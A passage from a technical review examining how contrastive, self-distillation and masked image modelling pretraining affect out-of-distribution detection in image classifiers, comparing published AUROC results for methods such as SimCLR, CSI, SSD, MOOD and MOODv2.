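The numerator uses only the two views of the same image, called a positive pair. The denominator sums the same quantity over every other view in the batch. In a batch of N images, these are the partner view and 2(N − 1) views of other images, called negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives. The temperature τ is a fixed positive number. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, but most later papers call it InfoNCE, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

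The contrastive loss is a cross-entropy whose logits are cosine similarities divided by the temperature τ, with the partner view as the correct class. A cosine can't exceed one, so these logits can't exceed 1/τ, however long training lasts. LogitNorm puts a similar limit on a classifier's logits.

MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), uses nearly the same loss but takes its negatives from a queue of vectors stored from earlier batches. If q is the vector of one view, k₊ that of its partner and kᵢ any vector in the comparison, all scaled to length one, the loss is

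ℓ = −log [exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)]

The queue makes the number of negatives independent of the batch size, but its vectors come from older versions of the network. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) explains that the stored vectors in an earlier method could be thousands of training steps out of date. MoCo limits this problem by computing the vectors with a second encoder that changes slowly. After each step, each weight in the second encoder becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the matching weight in the main encoder.

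The temperature controls how strongly the loss pushes away each negative relative to the others. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner view and the similarities below to three other images. The last two columns give each of these three images' share of the total force pushing the negatives away.

| Negative | Similarity | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
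| Another dog | 0.7 | 68% | 99.7% |
| Horse | 0.1 | 21% | 0.2% |
| Truck | −0.2 | 11% | 0.01% |

At the lower temperature, nearly all the repulsion acts on the other dog, which a classifier should keep close. A low temperature separates neighbouring images well but, according to *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022), is less tolerant of "negatives" that belong together. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls this trade-off the uniformity-tolerance dilemma.

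Lowering the temperature also reduces the loss in this example from 0.68 to 0.13, leaving less to learn. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) gives this as the reason for its results. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's loss and used a distance score to detect CIFAR-100 images. AUROC was 89.5% at a temperature of 0.5, 85.5% at 0.1 and 71.6% at 0.01. Classification accuracy also fell, from 90.5% to 86.9% and then 76.7%, so low temperatures seem to have made the features worse in general.

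### Alignment, uniformity and length

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed what the contrastive loss rewards when there are very many negatives. They scale every vector u to length one, so that all of them lie on a sphere, and define two quantities:

- alignment: E ‖u(x) − u(x⁺)‖^α, the average distance between two views of the same image, raised to a power α > 0
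- uniformity: log E exp(−t‖u(x) − u(y)‖²), which is lowest when the vectors of independent images x and y spread evenly over the sphere (t is a positive constant)

As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[u(x)·u(x⁺)] + Eₓ log E_y exp(u(x)·u(y)/τ)

The first term is smallest only when both views of every image have the same vector (perfect alignment). The second is smallest when the vectors are spread perfectly evenly, if the encoder can produce such a spread. No encoder can achieve both with a finite training set, because perfect alignment reduces each image to a single point and finitely many points can't cover a sphere evenly. Wang and Isola also trained small networks with two-dimensional outputs on CIFAR-10, and the contrastive features were spread more evenly around the circle than the supervised ones.

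Under neural collapse, the features of K classes gather at K points, which is nearly the opposite of a uniform spread. A uniform spread keeps more information about each image but leaves less empty space for OOD images. Uniformity describes only the training images' vectors and does not determine where the vectors of other images will be.

The loss depends only on directions, so doubling the length of u does not change it. Length can still carry information, because training affects it. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) proves that each gradient step on u either lengthens it or leaves its length unchanged. The gradient is perpendicular to u because changing u's length does not affect the loss. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step of length d takes the norm from ‖u‖ to √(‖u‖² + d²), so a vector of length 1 grows to about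 1.12 after a step of 0.5.

Training a real network changes weights that all images share, so the theorem doesn't give the norm of an unseen image. Draganov and colleagues argue that images with common features benefit from more of these steps and end up with longer vectors. Their measurements fit this. After 512 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, or with SimSiam (a method without negatives), norms were slightly smaller for CIFAR-10 test images than for training images, and much smaller for CIFAR-100 images. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern.

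Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, had already noticed this difference and used it in a detection score. They suspected another cause, that it is easier to bring two views relatively close by lengthening their vectors than by moving the vectors together. The proof by Draganov and colleagues explains the difference without this incentive.

Results about the norm of u may not hold for z, which is the vector an ordinary classifier receives. In the ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues used, z has 2,048 dimensions and u has 128. The loss never normalises z, and the projector can map long and short feature vectors to the same direction.

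The length of z affects the logits, since f(x) = Wz + b. If the encoder stays frozen, the head can't change the ratio between the feature lengths of ID and OOD images. It can only make W larger, which scales the logits of both groups together, apart from the offsets b. Contrastive training therefore fixes the feature geometry, and cross-entropy determines how the head maps those features to logits.

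### SupCon, SwAV and DINO

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced SupCon, which adds labels to the contrastive loss. Every image of the same class in the batch becomes a positive, in addition to the other view of the same image. For a view q with the set of positives P,

ℓ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [exp(q·k_p/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)]

where the inner sum runs over all the other views. If P contains only the partner view, this is the ordinary contrastive loss. Implementations differ slightly. Tack and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues both write the sum over positives inside the logarithm, so their SupCon results don't come from exactly this formula.

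SupCon pulls the representations of all dog images together, so it encourages the network much less than SimCLR does to preserve differences between individual dogs. Like SimCLR, it needs a separately trained classification head.

SwAV trains a network to predict the cluster of one view of an image from the features of another, without comparing pairs of images (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020, *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*). As *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) describes, the method keeps a set of learned vectors called prototypes, one per cluster, and divides the views in a batch evenly among them. It then takes the dot products of one view's features with all the prototypes, applies a softmax, and uses cross-entropy to match the result to the other view's assignment. The even split stops the network from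 putting every image in one cluster. SimCLR uses negatives to prevent this kind of collapse.

DINO also uses no negatives. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) describe it as self-distillation without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. The network and its slowly updated copy, the "teacher", could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, so DINO centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent this. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) lists DINO as self-distillation rather than contrastive.

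SwAV and DINO both use a softmax during training, but its outputs don't correspond to the classifier's classes. A high probability from this softmax means that an image clearly matches some learned pattern, and an OOD image may match one too.

### Reasons to expect better or worse detection

The main argument for these objectives is that they keep detail, which might reveal that an image is unfamiliar. A classifier of cats and trucks can ignore most of what distinguishes one cat from another, whereas SimCLR has to tell individual photographs apart. DINO's features contain such detail. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* used the attention maps of a vision transformer to outline objects, and the overlap with the true outlines was 45.9% for a DINO model and 27.3% for a supervised one.

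That tests the features, not OOD detection. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) tested detection with distance and density scores. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a distance score, MoCo had a slightly higher AUROC than cross-entropy on SVHN (90.8% against 89.1%) but a much lower one on CIFAR-100 (78.4% against 87.5%). Retaining detail may therefore help detect far-OOD images, but it didn't replace class information for near-OOD ones.

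Retained detail might not help MSP or energy much, because both scores are computed from the logits. A linear head with K classes has K weight vectors, so the logits depend on at most K directions in the features. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, that is at most 10 directions out of 2,048. Detail that the encoder retains outside those directions can affect a distance score but not the logits.

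*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests the argument from an even spread more directly, though in a different setting. It studies classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue or rock samples, and improves them with teacher-guided training, which spreads the variance of the features more evenly over their directions. Distance scores improved throughout. MSP and energy also improved on average but got worse on some datasets. The paper attributes this to the same redistribution, which could weaken confidence scores that were already useful because of the boundaries between classes.

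The augmentations could make detection worse because SimCLR trains the encoder to give the same output when an image's crop and colours change. The encoder may therefore discard colour information that would help detect OOD images. Tack and colleagues tested the effect of such invariances by training a ResNet-18 on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treating the other nine as OOD. Plain SimCLR reached an average AUROC of 87.9% with their score. Adding rotation to the augmentations, so that the network learned to ignore it, lowered this to 76.5%. Shuffling parts of the image lowered it to 73.1%, while blurring made no difference.

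But removing the colour changes that SimCLR already used also hurt. AUROC fell to 78.8% without colour jitter and to 78.4% without random conversion to grey, so learning to ignore colour evidently helped in this test. One explanation is that colour gives the network a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph have such similar colour histograms that a network could match views from these alone, without learning anything about the objects.

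*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that minimising the contrastive loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder learns every useful feature, because one easy feature may be enough to tell the images apart and can suppress the others. The paper proposes altering the training so that the network has to use several features. An encoder that relied on background colour would probably miss an unfamiliar object against a familiar background, but this is an inference from the paper's argument. The colour results of Tack and colleagues are consistent with it, but they don't establish that suppression was the cause.

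### Rotation prediction, CSI and SSD

The first influential experiment used rotation prediction rather than contrastive training. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and added a second head that predicted whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They reasoned that a network may be able to recognise a zebra from its texture alone, but needs to know its shape to tell whether it is upside down.

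Their detection score combined how far the class probabilities were from uniform with how badly the second head predicted the rotations. The printed formula adds these two terms, but one needs its sign reversed, because the first tends to be higher for ID images and the second for OOD images. They compared this score with the MSP of an ordinary classifier.

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, rotation |
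| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4 | 8.9 |
| Places365 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Mean of eight sets | 91.4 | 96.2 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

The comparison changes the training and the score together, so it doesn't show whether the class probabilities improved. Testing the rotation-trained network with MSP would have shown this. The near-OOD gain is also modest, with FPR95 on CIFAR-100 falling by one point. The paper's claim of a large benefit on difficult, nearby outliers rests more on its one-class tests, where predicting rotations and shifts gave a mean AUROC of 90.1% on CIFAR-10, against 87.3% for a supervised detector trained with extra outlier images. These tests also used a purpose-built score, because a model of a single class has no class probabilities to compare.

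CSI combined rotation with contrastive learning. Because treating a rotated image as a positive made detection worse, Tack and colleagues treated it as a negative, so the network learned to tell an image from its rotated copies. They also added a head that predicts the rotation. Together, these changes raised AUROC in the one-class test on CIFAR-10 from SimCLR's 87.9% to 94.3%.

The basic CSI score multiplies two quantities, the cosine similarity to the nearest training image and the norm of the test image's vector:

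s(x) = maxₘ sim(u(xₘ), u(x)) · ‖u(x)‖

The full score sums this product over the four rotations and adds outputs of the rotation head. It relies heavily on the norm, which does not affect the contrastive loss. With the CSI-trained network, the norm alone reached 92.7% on one-class CIFAR-10, the similarity alone 90.1%, and their product 93.3%. When trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, the full method reached 99.8% with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data and 89.2% with CIFAR-100. None of these results use softmax confidence over classes.

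Tack and colleagues also ran a version with labels, in which they did use MSP. They trained encoders with either SupCon or a form of CSI that treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate class, then trained linear heads to classify the images. All figures are percentages. ImageNet-30 is a 30-class subset of ImageNet, and its last column is the mean over eight OOD datasets, including datasets of birds, food and textures.

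| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 accuracy | Mean AUROC, ImageNet-30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 93.0 | 88.6 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
| SupCon | 93.8 | 97.3 | 88.6 | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| CSI | 94.8 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| CSI, averaged over four rotations | 96.1 | 97.9 | 92.2 | 97.8 | 95.0 |

Some of the gain appears in softmax confidence. SupCon improved MSP detection of both near-OOD and far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-30, however, it was worse than cross-entropy on five of the eight OOD datasets, although it classified the ID images more accurately. The ImageNet-30 comparison used only one training run per method, so the small differences mean little.

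CSI improved MSP on every dataset, but its advantage over SupCon comes from the rotated copies. The comparison doesn't include cross-entropy training on the same combinations of class and rotation, which would show whether that advantage requires the contrastive loss.

SSD uses ordinary SimCLR training and puts the detection work into a distance score. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without labels, scaled its features to length one, and computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

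s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

which divides the squared distance along each principal direction by the variance in that direction. This helps because the directions with the most variance turned out to be the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and an ordinary distance gives them the most weight.

Sehwag and colleagues tested whether labels were needed by training a supervised network for equally long and scoring it in the same way. The self-supervised features did better in 15 of the 23 dataset pairs in their table and tied in three (in the text, they report 16 pairs and a success rate of 56%). Both reached 90.6% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, but with the roles reversed, SimCLR reached 69.6% and the supervised network 55.3%.

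The apparent advantage of contrastive features in that last near-OOD result depends on the score. With plain MSP, an ordinary supervised classifier reached 78.0% on the same pair, better than either network did with the Mahalanobis distance. Sehwag and colleagues then trained an encoder with SupCon. Detection reached 72.1% with the distance score on its features and 78.3% with the softmax probabilities of a small two-layer head. Contrastive training had improved detection by 14 to 17 points with the distance score but by only 0.3 points with softmax confidence.

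### What work from 2025 and 2026 says of these gains

Later studies support parts of these results but not a general advantage. Draganov and colleagues reproduced the difference in norms with two training methods and explained it. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) still describes CSI's performance as state of the art. It also notes that CSI combines 12 scores, three for each of the four rotations, using a fixed formula that offers no clear way to add others. Because CSI combines so many scores, its performance is weak evidence of how much a single standard confidence score would gain from the same training.

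*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) finds that detectors trained without labels do poorly on "adjacent" OOD images, which are especially similar to the ID data. This agrees with the weak near-OOD results for MoCo and is evidence against the idea that detail alone can make up for missing labels.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* also tested supervised contrastive training, which adds labels to the contrastive loss, on eight single-domain datasets and concluded that it doesn't reliably fix the detection failures studied in the paper. The improvement in MSP that Tack and colleagues found with SupCon on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on the dataset, as their ImageNet-30 results suggested.

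Krumpl and colleagues compared networks, including contrastive models, that shared the same architecture and training data. They found that many post-hoc detectors work well on networks trained in the usual supervised way but worse on networks trained differently. The decline is smaller for detectors that use more of the network's internal features. A detector may therefore perform worse on a contrastive model because its score is a poor match for the features, even if the features themselves separate ID from OOD images.

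### Softmax confidence from class names

Contrastive models trained on images and captions can produce a softmax over classes without a trained classification head. CLIP, the best-known example, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training objective treats an image and its caption as a positive pair, and an image and the captions of other images as negative pairs. This places images and text in the same space, where their vectors can be compared directly.

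*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) uses this in a method called Maximum Concept Matching. The text encoder turns each class name, usually in a short phrase such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector tₖ. The cosine similarities between the image vector u(x) and these text vectors serve as logits:

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sim(u(x), tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(u(x), tⱼ)/τ)

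This is MSP with class names in place of learned weights. The list of names defines which images count as ID and can be changed without training. Cosine similarities span a narrow range, so the temperature τ strongly affects the probabilities. For similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, the highest probability is 0.36 at τ = 1 and 0.9999 at τ = 0.01.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the similarities, as it does with ordinary logits. An image with similarities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 gets the same score as the one above, although it matches every class name less well.

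On a difficult task with semantically similar ID and OOD classes, Maximum Concept Matching improved AUROC by 13.1 points over a common baseline that used only visual features. The contrastive objective alone can't explain the gain, because captions supply information about classes that SimCLR never receives. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* similarly attributes the good performance of CLIPN, another detector based on CLIP, to labels in the pretraining data.

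## What masked image modelling changes

Contrastive learning and self-distillation compare whole views of images. Masked image modelling (MIM) is a more local task, in which the network sees part of an image and predicts the rest. Two papers from one research group, the first subtitled "Masked Image Modeling is All You Need", report that MIM gives much better OOD detection than training on labels or contrastive learning. But the masked models in those papers also trained on a very large set of class labels, so it is hard to tell how much the masking contributed.

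### Predicting tokens and predicting pixels

*BEiT* (2021) introduced a form of MIM in which the network predicts codes instead of colours. A separate network, the tokeniser, converts the intact image into discrete visual tokens, one per patch, from a fixed vocabulary. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 has 196 patches and therefore 196 tokens. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches, in rectangular blocks, and passes the damaged image x̃ through a vision transformer. At each hidden position i the transformer outputs a vector hᵢ, which a linear layer and a softmax turn into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

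p(z | x̃) = softmax(W_c hᵢ + b_c)

The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token zᵢ over the set M of hidden positions:

L = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(zᵢ | x̃)

The loss is a classifier's cross-entropy with tokens in place of classes, and *mc-BEiT* (2022) describes it as single-choice classification. If the correct token gets a probability of 0.25 at one position and 0.5 at another, those positions add 1.39 and 0.69 to the loss. The tokeniser can be an autoencoder that learned its vocabulary by compressing and reconstructing images, so no labels are needed.

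A masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the pixels themselves. It usually hides 75% of the patches, and its encoder processes only the visible quarter. A smaller decoder receives the encoded patches, with placeholders where the hidden ones belong, and outputs colour values x̂ᵢ for each hidden patch. The loss is the average squared error:

L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

BEiT has no separate decoder, as *Teaching Matters* (2022) points out, so its encoder has to do all the work of prediction.

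The two losses treat uncertainty differently. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the expected squared error of a prediction a is ½a² + ½(1 − a)². This is lowest at a = 0.5, a grey that matches neither possibility. When two tokens are equally plausible, BEiT can instead give each a probability of one half. Its task therefore puts less weight on exact colours and more on what kind of patch is missing.

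Neither loss compares one image with another, so neither directly groups photographs of cats in one part of the feature space and dogs in another. Class clusters can still form as a by-product, because features that identify an animal as a cat also help the network fill in its missing ear. MSP and energy scores still require a classification head, because the token softmax only gives the network's confidence about individual patches.

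### The shortcut argument

In *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose using MIM for OOD detection, in a method they call MOOD. They argue that a classifier needs to learn only whatever patterns separate its classes, so it will confidently assign an OOD image to a class if the image contains one of that class's patterns. Reconstruction requires information about the whole image, so a network trained this way should learn what ID images are like in general.

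In their follow-up paper, *MOODv2*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a classifier that uses pointed ears to tell cats from dogs, and so mistakes a fox for a cat. Masking often hides the ears, so a masked model must also learn from the rest of the animal.

The support for this explanation is indirect. Both papers cite research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a secret mark to training images and the trained network misclassifies any image that carries it. These attacks show that classifiers can learn shortcuts, but they don't show that shortcuts cause OOD detection to fail or that masked models avoid them. Neither paper measures how much a network relies on shortcuts.

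MOODv2 includes one check of reconstruction. Its masked models restored ImageNet photographs well, but added natural-looking light and shadow to textures and made sketches smoother and brighter. The paper reports the Euclidean distance between original and reconstruction for some examples, but doesn't use it as a detection score. A difference in how well a model reconstructs images is also weak evidence about a classifier's confidence after fine-tuning.

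The argument also has problems. BEiT, the model that both papers use, predicts tokens, so their description of it as learning the "pixel-level" distribution fits MAE better. In MOOD, the masked pretraining uses ImageNet-21k, a broad collection of about 14 million images, even when the ID dataset is CIFAR-10. What the network learns about the distribution of images at that stage therefore isn't specific to the ID classes. The network is first trained on CIFAR-10 during fine-tuning, when its task is ordinary classification.

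### What MOOD compared

Li and colleagues took vision transformers with three kinds of pretraining, fine-tuned them on the ID dataset and measured OOD detection. MoCo v3 is a version of MoCo for vision transformers. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over three OOD datasets for CIFAR and seven for ImageNet-30.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | ImageNet-30 as ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
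| Classification | 98.5 | 86.7 | 98.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 93.6 | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| MIM | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 |

MIM did best on average in each comparison, but its lead over classification was large only on CIFAR-100. More than half of that lead came from SVHN, where MIM raised AUROC from 78.0% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD test, MIM raised it from 93.5% to 98.3%. On ImageNet-30, classification was slightly better than MIM for dogs, pets and food.

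The shortcut argument also doesn't explain the middle row well. Li and colleagues treat contrastive learning as classification with made-up labels, which should lead to similar shortcuts. Yet MoCo v3 scored 5 to 13 points lower than classification with real labels, so something other than shortcuts must explain much of the difference between these models.

All the MIM figures in the table use the Mahalanobis distance, and the paper makes no such comparison of objectives with a confidence score. It does compare scores on what it describes as the MIM model:

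| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.4 | 83.2 | 90.3 |
| Entropy | 98.4 | 92.2 | 88.3 |
| Energy | 98.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 |

MSP and entropy usually agree closely, so a ten-point gap between them on CIFAR-10 would be very surprising. The MSP row probably doesn't describe the masked model. It repeats the figures the paper gives elsewhere for a baseline detector, and its values for SVHN and CIFAR-100 (88.6 and 85.8) are exactly those Tack and colleagues had published for an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy. The masked model's true MSP results are therefore unknown, though on CIFAR-10 they are likely to be close to the entropy results.

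If the MSP row does come from ordinary classifiers, the masked model did worse on ImageNet-30 with entropy (88.3%) and energy (85.6%) than an ordinary classifier did with MSP (90.3%). The problem is clearest with images of food. The masked model's features separated them from the ID classes very well (an AUROC of 96.6% with the Mahalanobis distance), but its logits did not (67.8% with energy).

A published supervised model allows a rough comparison by confidence on the hardest CIFAR pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. This model reached 95.53% with the Mahalanobis distance and 91.89% with MSP. MOOD's masked model reached 98.3% with the Mahalanobis distance, 94.1% with entropy and 93.5% with energy. The gain is two or three points with any of these scores, but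 part of it may come from size, since the masked model was a ViT-Large, with about three and a half times as many weights.

### How much the labels contributed

Li and colleagues trained MOOD's masked model in three stages: BEiT's masked pretraining on ImageNet-21k, classification training on ImageNet-21k with its labels, and fine-tuning on the ID dataset. The middle stage, called intermediate fine-tuning, follows a recommendation from the BEiT paper. The table below shows their ablation of this stage. The last column is the near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and the final row repeats the classification model for comparison. All the results for masked models use the Mahalanobis distance.

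| Training stages | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIM only | 74.5 | 62.2 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| MIM, ImageNet-21k labels | 93.1 | 78.2 | 98.2 | 62.0 |
| MIM, ID fine-tuning | 97.0 | 89.6 | 92.9 | 83.7 |
| MIM, ImageNet-21k labels, ID fine-tuning | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Classification, ID fine-tuning | 98.5 | 86.7 | 98.8 | 93.5 |

(The paper prints 68.2 in place of 78.2, but the three results behind that average are 74.3, 62.0 and 98.3.)

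Masked image modelling alone is not enough to detect OOD images. With ImageNet-30 as the ID dataset, its average AUROC was 51.1%, about the same as guessing. For flowers it was 28.6%, meaning that most flowers lay closer to the centre of the training features than most ID images did. Adding the ImageNet-21k labels raised the average to 98.2% before the network had trained on ImageNet-30. Fine-tuning on the ID labels then added less than one percentage point.

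A long stage of classification improved OOD detection on average for every ID dataset, with or without the final fine-tuning. This also counts against the simple form of the shortcut argument. If learning from labels filled the network with patterns that ruin OOD detection, that stage should have made detection worse.

The third row is perhaps the most useful, because it shows masked pretraining without the large labelled stage. Compared with the classification model, which learned from ImageNet-21k labels, this version was worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. On near-OOD images it was worse by ten points with CIFAR-100 as ID and by four (94.6% against 98.6%) with CIFAR-10 as ID. It was better than MoCo v3 on all three ID datasets, by between 3 and 14 points. If MoCo v3 also went without the labelled stage, as the paper's description suggests, this is evidence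 that masked pretraining is a better starting point than contrastive pretraining, at least for a distance score.

Masked pretraining also seems to improve detection beyond what labels alone achieve. Going from the classification row to the full MOOD recipe raised the average by about 1 point on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet-30. However, the size of these gains depends on how strong the classification model is. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, that model scored two points less than the smaller ViT-B/16 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so a stronger supervised model would probably have narrowed the gap.

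One-class tests follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, masked pretraining alone reached 72.2%, and the labelled stage raised this to 97.9%. CSI, the contrastive method that Li and colleagues aimed to outperform, reached 94.3% without labels or outside images.

The one-class ImageNet-30 experiment left out the labelled stage because ImageNet-21k includes labels for the OOD classes. Fine-tuning instead used images that all had the same label, and AUROC still rose from 75.2% to 92.0%. Label smoothing kept the loss above zero, so the weights continued to change even after every prediction was correct. Evidently some of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from adapting to the ID images, without any information about how their classes differ. The multi-class ImageNet-30 experiment did use the labelled stage, although the labels overlap with the OOD images there too.

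### MOODv2 on ImageNet

MOODv2 compares training objectives by MSP and energy, which MOOD does not. Li and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 models with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset and four OOD datasets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. BEiT v2 is a later version of BEiT with a different tokeniser. The ViM score combines the energy with the length of a feature vector's component outside the main directions of the training features. The figures are average AUROC in percent.

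| Pretraining | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ViT | 76.77 | 65.85 | 81.38 | 77.65 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.94 | 65.57 | 81.28 | 72.07 |
| DINOv2 | 51.83 | 65.21 | 62.04 | 61.32 |
| BEiT | 89.00 | 89.85 | 94.39 | 95.68 |
| BEiT v2 | 88.83 | 90.42 | 93.51 | 95.42 |

The masked models lead by about 12 points with MSP and 24 with energy, by far the largest differences between objectives in this literature for plain confidence scores. The supervised and contrastive models differ by only 0.17 points with MSP and 0.28 with energy, so the table gives no reason to prefer one to the other if the detector uses either score.

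MOODv2 also concludes that masked pretraining makes the choice of score less important. Across the scores in the paper, the supervised ViT ranges from 65.85% to 81.38% and BEiT from 89.00% to 95.68%, which supports the conclusion. The paper puts more weight on the standard deviation among logit-based scores, which falls from 4.76 points for the supervised ViT to 0.01 for BEiT. But that group contains only two scores, energy and the largest logit, so the standard deviation is just half the difference between them.

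With MSP, BEiT led the supervised ViT by 4.8 points on iNaturalist, 8.0 on OpenImage-O, 13.7 on Textures and 22.4 on ImageNet-O. Some images in Textures and ImageNet-O, where the lead is largest, show ID objects. ImageNet-O's images were also chosen to fool a particular classifier, so models that resemble it may score worse on them. Zhang and colleagues use none of the four as near-OOD sets, so the result mostly concerns far-OOD images.

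Energy did 11 points worse than MSP on both the supervised ViT and MoCo v3. Because the two models were pretrained so differently, the equal drop suggests a shared cause, and the recipe for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K is an obvious candidate. Harun and colleagues, for example, found energy close to useless on networks trained with label smoothing. If BEiT was fine-tuned with a different recipe, that could explain part of its lead with energy.

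The logits can also reflect more of what the encoder retains than they can with CIFAR-10's ten classes. The head in Jingyao Li's *MOODv2* code maps 768-dimensional features to 1,000 classes, so a change to the features in any direction can in principle change the logits.

MIM's advantage for confidence scores didn't extend to CIFAR-10. In the appendix, DINOv2 had the highest AUROC with MSP (76.59%, against 59.68% for BEiT and 52.25% for the supervised ViT) and with energy (80.20%, against 67.10% and 40.65%). These figures also need care because the models were never trained on CIFAR-10, so the scores measured confidence in ImageNet classes. Some networks were more confident on the OOD photographs than on the small, enlarged CIFAR-10 images. With the Mahalanobis distance, every model scored above 99%, so that test can't distinguish the objectives.

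DINOv2 also fits the slogan poorly, because MOODv2 lists it as contrastive but its training includes iBOT, a masked-prediction task. It scores 51.83% with MSP on ImageNet, barely better than guessing. This conflicts with good results for DINOv2 elsewhere, so a poorly matched head is at least as likely to explain the score as the training objective.

### Whether the rival models had the same labels

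According to *MOODv2*, all its models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which leaves open whether each one learned from the ImageNet-21k labels or only from the images. The repository's code loads its BEiT weights in the format of MMPretrain, a library of vision models, and the published descriptions of such weights give some indication of whether labels were used.

The masked models were almost certainly also trained on ImageNet-21k labels. MMPretrain lists a base-size BEiT with ImageNet-21k training at 85.28% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and another without it at 83.10%. Microsoft, which released BEiT, describes intermediate fine-tuning on ImageNet-22k, another name for the same collection, after the masked stage. timm's *Model card for beitv2_base_patch16_224.in1k_ft_in22k_in1k* describes the same labelled stage for BEiT v2.

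MoCo v3, the contrastive model, probably had no such stage, since MMPretrain's *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* lists its weights only for ImageNet-1K. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) gives DINOv2's training data as LVD-142M, a much larger collection, which DINOv2 used without labels. If MOODv2 used these public weights, the BEiT model it compares with MoCo v3 had a different objective and was also trained on millions of labelled images.

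Such labels help even without masking. In all seven matched pairs of supervised models in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k did better than the one trained on ImageNet-1K alone, with an FPR95 4.7 points lower on average. This gain is much smaller than MOODv2's lead, but the test is also much harder.

The supervised ViT should, by definition, have been trained with ImageNet-21k labels, yet it did no better than MoCo v3. Its results are suspiciously weak. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BiT, a supervised convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K, on the same four OOD datasets. BiT reached 90.91% with the ViM score, compared with 77.65% for the supervised ViT in MOODv2. With the best of the older scores, BiT reached 86.62%, which is also higher than any result for the supervised ViT.

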